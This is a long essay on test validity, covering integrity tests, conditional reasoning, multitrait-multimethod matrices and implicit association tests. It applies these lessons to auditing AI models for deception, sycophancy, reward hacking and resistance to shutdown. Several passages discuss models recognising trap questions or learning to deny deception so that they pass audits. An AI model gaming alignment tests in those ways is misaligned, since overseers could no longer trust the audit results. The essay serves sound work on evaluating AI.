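Many American employers relied on polygraphs until 1988, when Congress barred most private employers from using them on applicants. By 1990, according to the legal website FindLaw, an estimated 6,000 organisations were giving up to 5 million written integrity tests a year. A congressional committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, whether the tests could predict dishonesty. OTA's *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990) reports that employers used the tests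 mainly for less skilled jobs, such as shop assistant. Some employers also hoped that testing applicants would help their defence if they were sued for careless hiring.

### Overt and personality-based tests

An overt test contains direct questions about dishonesty. OTA's examples include "How easy is it to get away with stealing?" and "Do you think it is stealing to take small items home from work?" Some also include questions about what applicants have stolen.

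Publishers of personality-based tests score the answers for traits such as dependability, which they expect to predict absence and rule-breaking as well as theft. The questions don't mention theft. An applicant might answer "How often do you blush?", report how often they make the bed, or mark "I like to take chances" as true or false.

Both kinds of test are self-reports. The personality-based test hides only the purpose of its questions, and an applicant for a cashier's job may still guess that saying they enjoy taking risks won't help them get the job.

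It is surprising that overt tests work at all. OTA points out that admitting a past theft is honest, so a thief who reforms and starts telling the truth could score worse than before. But many of the questions ask for opinions, not confessions. Someone who steals may sincerely believe that most people do, and give an answer that seems normal to them. Applicants don't have to be fully candid either, because their ranking stays the same if they all make themselves look better by about the same amount.

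The tests may also measure something broader than a tendency to steal. Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1992), in *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests*, looked at studies that tested applicants and later compared their scores with evidence from employers. After statistical corrections, overt tests correlated .39 with misconduct of all kinds but only .13 with theft. Ones and colleagues suspect the tests mainly measure conscientiousness. This would help to explain why the tests still work when some answers are dishonest, because an applicant who is careless about work may also be careless about working out the best answers.

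### A logic test with a hidden purpose

The psychologist Lawrence James tried to avoid self-report altogether. His conditional reasoning test looks like a test of logic but is meant to show which justifications for aggression a person finds reasonable.

Bing, Davison and colleagues (2014), in *The Development, Investigation, and Extension of the Integrative Typology of Aggression*, give a sample problem. Test-takers read an explanation of the saying "an eye for an eye" and choose one of four answers about what is wrong with it as a plan. Two answers make no sense, such as that the plan works only at certain times of the year. The other two are defensible. One is that the plan offers no friendly way to settle a conflict, and the other is that people cannot strike until they are attacked. Choosing the second of these counts towards a high aggression score.

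The theory is that aggressive people habitually assume that others mean them harm and that retaliation is fair, so some conclusions seem more logical to them. They can reveal these assumptions without describing themselves, and perhaps without knowing it.

James, McIntyre and colleagues (2005) reported an impressive early result in *A Conditional Reasoning Measure for Aggression*, an average correlation of .44 between test scores and aggressive behaviour across 11 studies. Five years later, Berry, Sackett and Tobares pooled data from more than twice as many people in *A Meta-Analysis of Conditional Reasoning Tests of Aggression* and found a correlation of only .16 with misconduct at work. For the version sold to employers, it was .10. They got almost the same results when they used the coding decisions of James's team, so the drop seems to come mostly from the additional studies.

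Some of those studies recorded only whether a rare event had happened, which was bound to produce low correlations. One of the integrity-test studies that OTA reviewed shows why. An employer hired 3,790 people regardless of their scores, and later found that 3.4% of those who had failed the test had stolen, compared with 1.0% of those who had passed. Those who had failed were caught over three times as often, but the correlation was only about .08 because so few people in either group were caught. When Berry and his co-authors left out studies with rare yes-or-no outcomes, the correlation for conditional reasoning rose to about .25, still far below .44.

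Bing and colleagues propose combining the test with a questionnaire. Someone who claims to be peaceful on the questionnaire but chooses the aggressive answers on the test might avoid open conflict and harm colleagues in subtler ways. The two measures and their interaction explained 36% of the differences in dishonesty in a laboratory study of 62 people, and 8% of the differences in active misconduct towards the employer in a workplace.

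Hiding a test's purpose doesn't guarantee that it will be hard to fake, either. *Justifying Counterproductive Work Behaviors and an Integrity‐based Conditional Reasoning Test* describes a version of the conditional reasoning test that covers workplace misconduct in general. Its results were encouraging when people answered honestly, but it was easier to fake than hoped.

An auditor could write similar problems for an AI model. One might describe a company that reviews everything its software agents do, and ask what is wrong with the policy. The auditor could offer both "It delays urgent repairs" and "Agents have to wait until the reviewers are busy" as sensible answers. But the model might well recognise the second as a trap. Even if it consistently preferred that answer, the auditor would need to compare this preference with what the model does as an agent.

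### From .41 to .15

The 1992 report by Ones and colleagues covered 665 correlations, with 576,464 data points, from more than 180 studies, technical reports and personal communications. One of its figures, a correlation of .41 between integrity scores and supervisors' later ratings of job performance, became famous through the journal version, *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993).

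The .41 comes from a small part of this evidence, 23 correlations from 6,674 people. Ones and colleagues had good reason to choose these, because the studies tested real applicants and collected the ratings afterwards, as an employer would. The figure includes two corrections. One allows for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings, whose reliability Ones and colleagues put at .52. The other allows for range restriction, the narrower spread of scores that remains after employers reject or dismiss some people. Undoing both corrections gives a correlation of about .25.

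Nearly 20 years later, Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, analysed 104 studies that met professional standards for validating a test. Their estimates, corrected for unreliable outcomes but not for range restriction, were much lower for job performance:

| Outcome | Correlation with integrity score |
|---|---|
| Job performance, all studies | .15 |
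| Job performance, test publishers' studies | .27 |
| Job performance, other studies | .12 |
| Misconduct, all studies | .32 |
| Misconduct, self-reported | .42 |
| Misconduct, reported by other people | .11 |
| Misconduct, from employee records | .15 |

Correcting for range restriction as well would raise the figure for job performance only from .15 to .18.

The gap matters to employers. With a correlation of .41, about 63 of every 100 applicants with above-average scores would perform better than average, compared with about 55 at .15. The estimated benefit of adding an integrity test to an ability test shrinks even more. Ones and colleagues calculated that the two together would correlate .65 with performance in medium-complexity jobs, 27% higher than for an ability test alone. If we keep their other assumptions but replace .41 with .15, the gain is about 4%.

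### The replies

Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran (2012), in *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well*, replied that Van Iddekinge and colleagues had used only part of the available evidence and had included some scales that weren't integrity tests. They also objected that the new analysis examined influences such as the type of outcome one at a time. This objection is reasonable because features of studies tend to occur together. In the 1992 data, for instance, every study that used admissions of misconduct had collected them at about the same time as the test scores, so a high correlation in those studies might come from the admissions or from the timing.

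The test publishers replied separately in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (Harris, Jones and colleagues, 2012). They complained of coding errors and of the exclusion of laboratory studies, comparisons between known groups, and studies that tracked losses across a whole organisation. They also thought the analysis gave too little attention to misconduct, which the tests predict better than they predict job performance. The two sides' figures for misconduct are not so far apart. Van Iddekinge and colleagues' overall estimate of .32 is respectable, although it depends heavily on self-reports.

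In their rejoinder, *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012), Van Iddekinge and colleagues reported that only about 30% of the studies they could obtain from the 1993 analysis met their criteria, and they defended leaving out the rest. Some of the excluded studies, for example, checked integrity tests against polygraph results and found corrected correlations as high as .80, which probably reflect the polygraph sessions more than conduct at work.

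Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, investigated the gap between .41 and .15 by comparing the most similar parts of the two analyses, the studies that followed real applicants and didn't rely on self-reported outcomes. They concluded that different entry rules, statistical corrections, and chance in which studies were available were all unlikely to explain the gap. They couldn't identify the cause because neither team had published a full list of the correlations it used.

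A later reanalysis lowered the famous figure for another reason. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that earlier meta-analyses of many hiring methods had misapplied corrections for range restriction. Such a correction exaggerates a test's validity if the sample's range was never restricted. Master-HR's *New study providing updated validity estimates* gives the revised figure for integrity tests as .31, with a standard deviation of .20 between settings. In 1992, Ones and colleagues had estimated that standard deviation as zero and concluded that an employer could expect .41 in any setting. With the revised figures, and assuming a bell curve, the correlation would be below .05 in about one setting in ten.

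### Who produced the evidence

The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) warned in 1990 that nearly all the research on integrity tests came from people working for the tests' publishers, and that independent researchers had not replicated it. The publishers asked OTA not to cite their unpublished studies. OTA concluded that the research did not clearly support or refute the claim that the tests predict dishonesty. Jones, Arnold and Harris (1990), in *Integrity Testing*, attacked the OTA report as misleading. All three later signed the publishers' reply to Van Iddekinge and colleagues.

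Ones and colleagues also depended on test publishers. They calculated 126 of their 665 correlations from data that publishers or test authors had sent them, some of it as computer printouts that nobody had written up. They compared published and unpublished results and found almost no difference, but this comparison can't rule out that publishers influenced the results, because their staff also produced much of the published research.

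The difference between .27 and .12 doesn't prove that publishers distorted their results. Ones and colleagues argue that other explanations are possible and even likely. For example, publishers might have access to larger groups of real applicants, or might study established tests while academics try out new ones. To find out, publishers and academics would need to study the same test in similar jobs and measure the same outcome.

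Anyone judging an AI audit should ask the same question about the audit method. If a company that built or sells the method reports that it catches 90% of deceptive models, readers need to know how many versions the company tried, which models it left out, and whether outsiders can rerun the test. The company may honestly get better results than outsiders because its staff know how to use the method, but anyone using it without their help should expect results closer to those of outsiders. Readers also need the individual results as well as a summary figure. In the dispute over integrity tests, even specialists couldn't work out why two careful analyses disagreed, because they didn't have the individual results.

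### Checking one self-report against another

Validity also depends on where the information about misconduct comes from. For *Overt integrity tests versus personality-based measures of delinquency*, Frost and Rafilson (1989) had 105 employees anonymously complete an overt integrity test, a personality-based one, and a checklist of their own thefts and other misconduct. Anonymity makes confessions more believable, but candid people will still tend to look bad on both the tests and the checklist, and people who lie on both will look honest, so the tests and the checklist can agree even if neither matches what people did.

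In the 1992 analysis, integrity tests correlated .58 with admissions of misconduct and .32 with evidence from other sources. Among current employees, the corrected correlation between overt tests and admissions of general misconduct was .99. The two are practically the same measure, as might be expected given that some overt tests ask people to admit misconduct.

Records have faults too. Employers don't catch most thieves, and if people who are good at passing the tests are also good at avoiding detection, the recorded correlation could be too high or too low. Some records don't measure theft. One study treated differences in how much money Salvation Army bell-ringers collected as evidence of stealing, though some of them may have stood on streets where people gave more.

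Ones and colleagues argue that it isn't clear which kind of evidence is better, and they cite research on young offenders in which admissions correlated about .50 with actual behaviour. They also considered whether poor records could explain the low correlation of .13 between test scores and theft. Even if the records had a reliability of only .30, correcting for it would raise the correlation to just .20. The correction allows for random gaps in the records, but not for thieves who are good at both passing the test and hiding their thefts.

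The equivalent mistake in an AI audit would be to validate a deception test by asking the models whether they had deceived anyone. A model that had learned to deny it could pass the test and then appear to confirm the result. An auditor has a better option than most employers, because software can log every file an agent opens and every message it sends. But someone still has to decide which of those actions were dishonest. If a second model decides by reading the first model's explanation of what it did, its judgment again relies partly on self-report.

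## Checking whether different measures of the same thing agree

Overt integrity tests agreed almost perfectly with admissions of misconduct, largely because both rely on what people say about their own dishonesty. Agreement between measures that work differently is better evidence, but a tester also needs something to compare that agreement with. Campbell and Fiske's 1959 multitrait-multimethod matrix makes this comparison possible. It is a table of correlations between at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods.

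### Reading the matrix

Suppose a driving school measures the patience and punctuality of its instructors. The instructors fill in a questionnaire about both, and their pupils rate them on both. The (invented) correlations might look like this:

| | Patience, questionnaire | Punctuality, questionnaire | Patience, pupils | Punctuality, pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patience, questionnaire | (.85) | | | |
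| Punctuality, questionnaire | .20 | (.80) | | |
| Patience, pupils | .50 | .15 | (.75) | |
| Punctuality, pupils | .10 | .55 | .60 | (.80) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities. The two measures of patience correlate at .50 and the two measures of punctuality at .55, so the two measures of each trait converge. Both correlations are well above those between different traits measured by different methods (.10 and .15), so the measures also discriminate between the traits.

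Patience and punctuality correlate at .60 in the pupils' ratings but only .20 in the questionnaire. The higher correlation is a method effect, probably because pupils who like an instructor rate everything about them favourably.

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) restates Campbell and Fiske's rules for a study of ergonomic assessments. The reliabilities must be the highest figures in the table, and two measures of one trait should correlate more highly than measures of different traits, even when those of different traits share a method. The pupils' ratings break the second rule because .60 is higher than both .50 and .55, and a school that looked only at the .50 would miss this.

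### Three tests of racial attitudes

Early studies found almost no agreement between the IAT and evaluative priming, with correlations of .05 for racial attitudes and .06 for attitudes to smoking. Cunningham, Preacher and Banaji (2001), in *Implicit Attitude Measures*, suspected that random error was hiding a real relation. On each of four occasions, their 93 students took an ordinary IAT, an IAT with a deadline of about two-thirds of a second per answer, and an evaluative priming test with a similar deadline. All three tests used the same 12 faces.

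Scores on two different tests had an average correlation of .19. Cunningham and colleagues then treated a student's four scores on a test as imperfect measures of one lasting quantity, called a latent variable. The latent variables behind the three tests had an average correlation of .63.

The size of this increase depends on what counts as error. The tests' average internal consistency was .69, and correcting the .19 for this alone gives only about .28. Scores on the same test in different sessions correlated at .27 on average, and correcting the .19 for this gives about .70. Most of the increase therefore comes from allowing for changes between sessions. The .63 is an estimate of how well the tests would agree if every student took each test many times, not how well two single scores would agree.

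Shared format may also have contributed. The published correlations were highest between the two versions of the IAT, at .24 on average, compared with .19 between the ordinary IAT and priming and .12 between the faster IAT and priming.

### Self-esteem, race and politics

Indirect tests of self-esteem fared worse. Some, such as the IAT, measure how quickly people pair words such as "me" with pleasant words, and others measure how much people like their own initials. *Stalking the Perfect Measure of Implicit Self-Esteem* (Bosson, Swann and Pennebaker, 2000) compared seven such tests and found that they did not correlate with one another. Only some gave consistent scores when people retook them. According to Falk and colleagues (2015), four ordinary questionnaires did far better in the same study, yet the IAT and the initials test became widely used.

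Rudolph and colleagues (2008) repeated the comparison with newer and more reliable tests. They found some agreement after reducing random variation and mismatches in what the tests measured, but the correlations were still low. Most of these tests show that people on average favour themselves, but they give different results for which people do so more than others.

Bar-Anan and Nosek examined whether agreement depends on the topic. Their seven indirect tests were the IAT, four related sorting tasks, evaluative priming and the affect misattribution procedure. The averages below come from their published correlations:

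| Topic | All 21 pairs of tests | IAT and its three closest relatives | Those four tests with priming or affect misattribution | Priming with affect misattribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-esteem | .17 | .30 | .10 | .06 |
| Race | .28 | .43 | .22 | .16 |
| Politics | .53 | .66 | .45 | .43 |

Agreement is weakest for self-esteem and strongest for politics in every column. Within each topic, the IAT and similar tests agree better with one another than with differently built tests, as we would expect from a method effect.

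### Why the tests disagree

Random error explains part of the difference between topics. The IAT and the affect misattribution procedure correlated at .14 for self-esteem, .27 for race and .45 for politics. Correcting for their retest correlations raises these figures to about .46, .74 and .65, with self-esteem still the lowest. The corrected figures are rough because each retest correlation comes from only about 100 people, but they suggest that random error could explain why the tests correlated less for race than for politics.

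Another possibility is that people differ too little. In data from the same project, about 90% of people associated themselves with good words, while 78% associated white people with good words and 69% associated Democrats with them. If nearly everyone is on the same side, small errors can change the ranking. Extreme scores can also create much of the apparent agreement. When Bar-Anan and Nosek dropped the most extreme 10% of scores on the racial version of the affect misattribution procedure, its internal consistency fell from .66 to .10.

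The tests may also reflect one attitude through different mental processes. Deutsch and Gawronski's experiments are good evidence that this can happen, because the same change had opposite effects on two tests. But different processes don't explain everything in the table. Averaged over the topics, priming and affect misattribution correlated at .23, no better than either did with the IAT. They might be expected to agree especially well with each other, because neither test names the social groups or asks people to sort by them.

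A more ambitious explanation is that the tests measure different attitudes. Bar-Anan and Nosek found the same order of topics when they compared indirect tests only with one another and when they compared self-reports only with one another. Psychologists have often explained the low correlation between the IAT and self-reports about race by saying that people hide their prejudice, but concealment can't easily explain why two indirect tests disagree.

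Agreement can be low even when there is little to hide. Summerville, Hsieh and Harrington (2010), in *A Multi-measure Investigation of the Divergence of Implicit and Explicit Consumer Evaluations*, tested attitudes towards a detergent, a fabric softener and a cold medicine. Two indirect tests correlated at about .20, and neither predicted how much people said they liked the products. (The participants worked for the company that made them, so they may have felt some pressure to be polite.)

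Finally, there may be no single attitude to measure. Someone may feel proud of their work and ashamed of their looks, and one test of self-esteem could pick up the pride while another picks up the shame. Bar-Anan and Nosek speculate that the self is a less clear-cut topic than politics. Rudolph and colleagues write that if the low correlations are accurate, implicit self-esteem either has several distinct parts or doesn't exist. We can't tell which from the correlations, because they would be low whether the tests measured unrelated feelings or nothing in particular.

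### Whether the IAT measures a second attitude

If people hold an implicit attitude separate from the one they report, indirect tests should agree with one another better than they agree with self-reports. Cunningham and colleagues found that the latent variables behind their three indirect tests correlated at .63 with one another, while the factor common to all three correlated at only .45 with a questionnaire about racism. In 2018, Bar-Anan and Vianello concluded from a much larger dataset that the evidence "supports the dual-attitude perspective".

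The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack disputes both conclusions in *The Implicit Association Test at Age 21*. He reanalysed the data with a model in which one attitude influences all the tests, including the self-reports. The model attributes any extra agreement between tests with the same format to the format itself. For Cunningham's students, this model fitted about as well as the original. The questionnaire was nearly as closely related to the single attitude (.40) as the IAT was (.47), and more closely than priming (.29).

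In the larger dataset, the supposed implicit attitude to race mostly reflected scores on the IAT and closely related tests. It was only weakly related to evaluative priming and not significantly related to affect misattribution. For politics, the implicit and explicit attitudes correlated at .89 even in a model that treated them as separate. Schimmack concludes that the apparent second attitude is mostly a method effect of the IAT.

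I find this convincing as an objection to claims that a second attitude has been demonstrated, but it doesn't show that there is only one, because the two models fit equally well. One correlation also counts against Schimmack's account. If the IAT format raised or lowered each person's scores in the same way on every topic, the format effects for race, self-esteem and politics should all correlate positively, but the correlation between self-esteem and politics was −.3. He acknowledges that a simple method effect wouldn't produce this.

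Kurdi, Ratliff and Cunningham replied in 2021 that other kinds of evidence also matter for validity, and that Schimmack's results are compatible with several theories of automatic thinking. One of these, the MODE model, needs only one attitude rather than separate implicit and explicit ones. On this view, an indirect test could still be useful when people aren't candid, though a questionnaire would usually be the better measure when they are.

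### Weak agreement among alignment tests

Researchers have recently begun to check whether tests of AI models also agree with each other. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment tests, covering problems such as deception, sycophancy and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The average correlation between the tests' rankings of the models was .107.

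This is weak, but probably not due to chance. When the researchers shuffled each test's scores among the models 10,000 times, the average correlation was between −.019 and .029 in 95% of the shuffles. The first principal component, the weighted combination of test scores that captures the most variation between models, explained 28.2% of the variance.

Jagadeesh and colleagues take this as a sign that shared tendencies partly drive a model's behaviour on very different tests. A more sceptical reading is that a model's rank on one test barely predicts its rank on another, and that the first component leaves nearly three-quarters of the variance unexplained.

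Both readings fit the numbers. If every pair of tests correlated at exactly .107, the first component would explain only about 13% of the variance. The share can be larger if some tests agree closely while others are unrelated or opposed. Having few models can also raise it, since the shuffled scores usually gave between 15.3% and 20.8%. The observed 28.2% is about ten percentage points above a typical chance result.

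The tests clustered somewhat by subject. For example, two tests of sycophancy agreed strongly, but two tests of reward hacking, EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, did not. With only 13 models, a single correlation has to reach about .55 to be statistically significant, so the disagreement between the reward hacking tests could be due to chance.

For each test, the researchers also used the first component of the other tests to predict the models' ranking. The predictions correlated with the actual rankings at .288 on average. Averaging alone could explain why this is much higher than .107, as with Hartshorne and May's tests of cheating. If 32 tests correlate at .107 with one another and with a new test, their average would correlate with the new test at about .29.

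Some of the agreement between tests reflects the models' ability. After the researchers removed the part of each score that correlated with performance on science, mathematics and programming tests, the average correlation fell to .063, still above chance. Successive models from one company may also improve on many tests at once for unrelated reasons, which would make the tests agree even if they measured separate things.

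A training experiment provides better evidence of a shared tendency. Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual training with training on health conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. This model did better than one that had the same amount of ordinary training on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including one for reward hacking in code. In a similar experiment with conversations on many subjects, rewarding general helpfulness instead of these traits produced no significant improvement.

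The training on many subjects also raised the model's refusal rate on the alignment tests from 13.2% to 23.9%. Refusing more often could improve scores on many tests without any deeper change. But the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only the questions that both models answered, so refusals don't explain most of the improvement.

### When format matters more than subject

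Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied Campbell and Fiske's approach to 56 benchmarks, or standard tests, and 53 models from many developers. They grouped the benchmarks by what their creators meant to measure, such as reasoning or bias, and correlated the models' rankings across benchmarks. They left eight benchmarks out of the main analysis, four because models scored too similarly and four because of problems with answer formats.

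Tests of the same ability agreed with each other but didn't distinguish that ability from others well. Reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as closely as with other reasoning tests. Safety tests meant to measure the same thing often didn't agree at all. Many correlations among tests of bias, refusing harmful requests and recognising unsafe content were close to zero or negative.

Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Desai and colleagues treat being too cautious and being too permissive as two concepts, since a model can fail in either way. The strong negative correlation between the two scores could also mean that both kinds of test mainly measure how readily a model refuses anything.

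The researchers then looked for method effects in the tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Some tests were multiple-choice, some compared a written answer with a fixed solution, and some used an AI model as a judge. Sharing a format predicted agreement between two tests about twice as strongly as sharing a subject (regression weights of .275 and .138). When the researchers distinguished only between tests with an AI judge and all other tests, the weight for format rose to .526 and the effect of subject disappeared. The effect of subject therefore depends on how finely one divides the formats, but format was the stronger predictor in both analyses.

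Tests of bias showed the same problem. A gender test and a race test from the same benchmark agreed with each other better than two tests of gender bias did. The opposite should happen if the tests measure racial bias and gender bias as distinct things.

BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, probably measures reasoning ability rather than bias. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and the researchers found that models' accuracy on BBQ agreed more closely with their scores on reasoning tests than with their scores on other bias tests. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report for a new model.

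Low agreement doesn't prove that the safety tests are bad. Desai and colleagues compare them with the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up scores for five signs. Those signs need not correlate, but a doctor still wants to know about all five. "Safety" may be a similar collection, in which case it would be a mistake to expect one part to predict the others.

### A general factor of alignment

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) found far stronger agreement. Petrova and Burden tested 24 models from nine developers in 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as admitting uncertainty and protecting privacy. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each response from 1 to 5. Scores for different behaviours correlated at .54 on average, and the first component explained 60.2% of the variance. Petrova and Burden compare this to the general factor in human intelligence, which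 accounts for people's tendency to perform similarly well or badly across many mental tests.

Part of the difference from OpenAI's .107 may come from the choice of models. Petrova and Burden included some that did well on nearly everything and others that did badly on nearly everything, and such a wide spread raises correlations. Ability also matters, since the general factor correlated at .72 with an index of the models' capabilities.

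Another likely reason is that one judge scored all 37 behaviours here on one scale, whereas the 33 tests in OpenAI's study had many formats and graders. The judge's scores correlated at .84 with people's average ratings of 50 scenarios, but the judge and the people rarely agreed on which specific faults a response had. If the judge's general impression of a response shaped all its scores, that would produce a strong general factor, just as the pupils' ratings made patience and punctuality seem related. To test this, the researchers could use different judges for different behaviours and see how far the correlations fall.

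Self-preservation was the only behaviour that didn't follow the general factor (its loading, or correlation with the factor, was −.11). Petrova and Burden suggest that it may conflict with other good behaviour, but with 24 models a correlation this small is hard to distinguish from no relation. Either way, an auditor could learn little from a high overall score about whether a model resists shutdown.

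### What an auditor can conclude

When two tests agree only weakly, an auditor shouldn't use a good result on one as evidence about the other. A model that passes a test for sycophancy may still deceive its users. The auditor should also report the two results separately, because an average could hide a serious failure on one.

Before concluding that the tests measure different things, the auditor should repeat each one on the same models to check its reliability. The auditor also needs enough models, and they need to differ enough to be ranked meaningfully. With 53 models, a correlation must reach about .27 to be statistically significant, and with 13 it must reach about .55.

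The auditor can then build a small matrix showing how well the measures agree. For instance, they could measure both sycophancy and reward-seeking with multiple-choice questions and by recording what models do in realistic tasks. If the two multiple-choice tests agree with each other more than either agrees with the behavior it was meant to predict, the auditor has probably learned more about how models answer multiple-choice questions than about their motives.

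Even a well-designed matrix can't show which of two conflicting tests is right about a particular model. If the multiple-choice test suggests a model flatters its users and the realistic task suggests it doesn't, the auditor needs evidence from outside both tests, such as records of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

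## Checking whether indirect scores predict behaviour

Researchers have mostly checked the IAT by comparing people's scores with their behaviour. If people with higher scores on the race IAT sit further from a Black stranger or rate Black job applicants lower, the score is useful even if it's unclear exactly what it measures. Psychologists have pooled hundreds of these comparisons, and their estimates of how well the IAT predicts behaviour have fallen from one review to the next.

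### Two reviews with different rules

In 2009, Greenwald and colleagues pooled 122 research reports covering 14,900 people and nine topics, ranging from consumer preferences to race. On average, IAT scores correlated .274 with behaviour, judgments and physiological reactions, while self-reports correlated .361. For behaviour between Black and white people, the IAT correlated more strongly than self-reports did, at .24 against .12. We would expect this if people hide their prejudice when answering questionnaires.

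Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, reviewed only studies of race and ethnicity. They found an average correlation of about .15 between the race IAT and behaviour, and concluded that the IAT predicted discrimination no better than simple questionnaires did. They also doubted that the questionnaires in the 2009 review were a fair comparison. Two other reviews had found that questionnaires about prejudice correlate about .25 with behaviour, twice the figure for the questionnaires used in the IAT studies. The IAT may have done better in the 2009 review because it was compared with poor questionnaires.

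Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) explain in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test* that most of the gap between the two IAT averages comes from the rules for including results. The 2009 review included a correlation only if theory or the study's authors predicted it would be positive. Oswald's team included any outcome that arguably measured discrimination. For example, this added 33 correlations, averaging about zero, between race IAT scores and how people treated or judged white people. When Greenwald and his co-authors applied the 2009 rules to the 2013 data on race, the average correlation rose to .20.

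The 2009 rules are suited to checking whether the test predicts behaviour where it should, but they let researchers decide what they expected after seeing the results. The zero correlation with behaviour towards white people is also a problem for the test, because a race IAT score depends as much on reactions to white faces as on reactions to Black ones. Greenwald and his co-authors acknowledge that researchers had no strong theoretical reason to expect that result.

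Both teams had outside interests. Greenwald and Nosek were officers of Project Implicit, a non-profit that develops and applies such tests. Three members of Oswald's team consulted for a company that provides services for legal uses of research on prejudice.

### Small correlations and large numbers of people

Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek argue that even a correlation of .15 between indirect scores and behaviour can matter if the behaviour affects many people, or the same person many times. A worked example helps show how much this argument establishes.

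Suppose a large company's managers promote Black candidates, on average, 4 percentage points less often than equally good white ones. The gap varies between managers, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and correlates .15 with their IAT scores. The expected gap would then be 4.75 points for managers who score one standard deviation above average on the IAT, and 3.25 points for those one standard deviation below. For every 10,000 Black candidates each group considers, about 475 would lose promotions under the first group and 325 under the second, and that difference of 150 is large enough to matter.

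However, the scores are of little use to the company. Of 100 managers with above-average scores, only about 55 would have above-average gaps. Even if every manager scored one standard deviation below average, Black candidates would still lose 325 promotions.

The correlation also doesn't measure how much discrimination there is. If every manager had the same gap of 4 points, Black candidates would lose 400 promotions, yet IAT scores would not correlate with the gap, because the gap would not vary between managers.

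In their example of repeated decisions, Greenwald and colleagues imagine an event that members of the majority get through 99% of the time and members of a minority 98%. After 25 such events, 78% of the majority and 60% of the minority have got through them all. Small disadvantages clearly do add up, but the correlation in this example (.04) is between a person's group and their outcome. The reviews measured the correlation between a decision-maker's IAT score and their decisions, and Greenwald and colleagues don't distinguish the two.

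Repetition does help the test in another way, because an average over many acts is easier to predict than the single act that most studies record. The same was true of Hartshorne and May's tests of cheating. If any two of a manager's decisions correlate at .23 and the IAT correlates at .15 with one decision, the IAT should correlate at about .27 with the average of ten.

Greenwald and his co-authors also describe a hypothetical police force, using figures from New York. They calculate that, with a correlation of .148, the annual difference between stops of Black and white people would be 9,976 smaller if every officer scored one standard deviation below the IAT average instead of one above it. But they based the variation in stops on differences between 76 precincts, which may not match the differences between officers. The calculation also can't show what would happen if the force lowered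 its officers' scores, unless whatever lowers the scores also changes how officers behave.

### A larger review and a lower average

*Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2019) pooled 217 research reports with 36,071 participants, on topics including race, gender, age, sexuality and illness. The average correlation between IAT scores and behaviour was about .10, but correlations varied widely between studies. The researchers expected 90% of true correlations to fall between −.14 and .32, and they warned that any single average would be misleading.

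The IAT predicted controllable and uncontrollable behaviour about equally well, although both the dual-attitude theory and the MODE model suggest that it should work best for behaviour that people can't easily control, such as body language. As expected, self-reports were better at predicting behaviour that people could control.

The design of the study mattered more. The correlation between test scores and behaviour averaged .37 in 13 studies that set out to test this link, used the standard IAT with opposite attributes such as "fat" and "thin", compared behaviour towards two groups, and chose a behaviour that closely matched the test. It was .02 in six studies that did badly on these points.

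The .37 correlation would support the IAT if it held up in new studies, but the researchers identified these features after the results were in. The first feature may partly depend on those results, since Kurdi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who happened to find a correlation may have made it the focus of their paper. The studies were also small, with a median of 40 people, too few to reliably detect a correlation below .43.

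Small studies can inflate an average if researchers mainly publish their successes. Kurdi and colleagues found no sign of this, and unpublished correlations were, if anything, higher than published ones. Schimmack, the psychologist who argued that the IAT and self-reports measure a single attitude, thinks their method would have missed this bias because the review included many correlations that the original researchers never cared about. In Replication Index's *Reevaluating the Predictive Validity of the Race Implicit Association Test*, he took only the main result from each of 60 published race studies. The average correlation was .20, but smaller studies had larger correlations, and correcting for this reduced the average to .11.

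In an earlier analysis, Replication Index's *The (lacking) predictive validity of the race IAT*, he looked only at race studies with at least 100 people and found a median correlation of .07. Some of these studies were poor tests of the IAT because they measured things like Black participants' own experiences of discrimination. Even so, neither of his analyses suggests a typical correlation close to .37.

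### What the IAT adds to a questionnaire

An employer or researcher who can ask people about their attitudes directly needs to know the IAT's incremental validity, which is how much it improves predictions of behaviour beyond a questionnaire. Researchers usually estimate this with a regression that predicts behaviour from both measures at once. Suppose the IAT correlates .11 with behaviour, a questionnaire correlates .18, and the two correlate .20 with each other, which is close to what Schimmack found for race. The questionnaire alone would explain about 3.2% of the variance in behaviour, and the two together about 3.8%.

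Kurdi and colleagues reported a more impressive result. When they used the IAT and self-report together to predict behaviour, the IAT had a unique standardised regression weight of .14 and self-report had one of .11. They corrected these weights for unreliability, but only a fifth of the studies reported the reliability of their IAT, so the researchers had to estimate the missing values from the reported ones.

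Schimmack objects that the .14 figure would apply only to a perfectly reliable IAT, and no IAT is perfectly reliable. Without correcting for unreliability, he estimated a weight of .08 for the race IAT only. This is the better figure for anyone deciding whether to give people the test.

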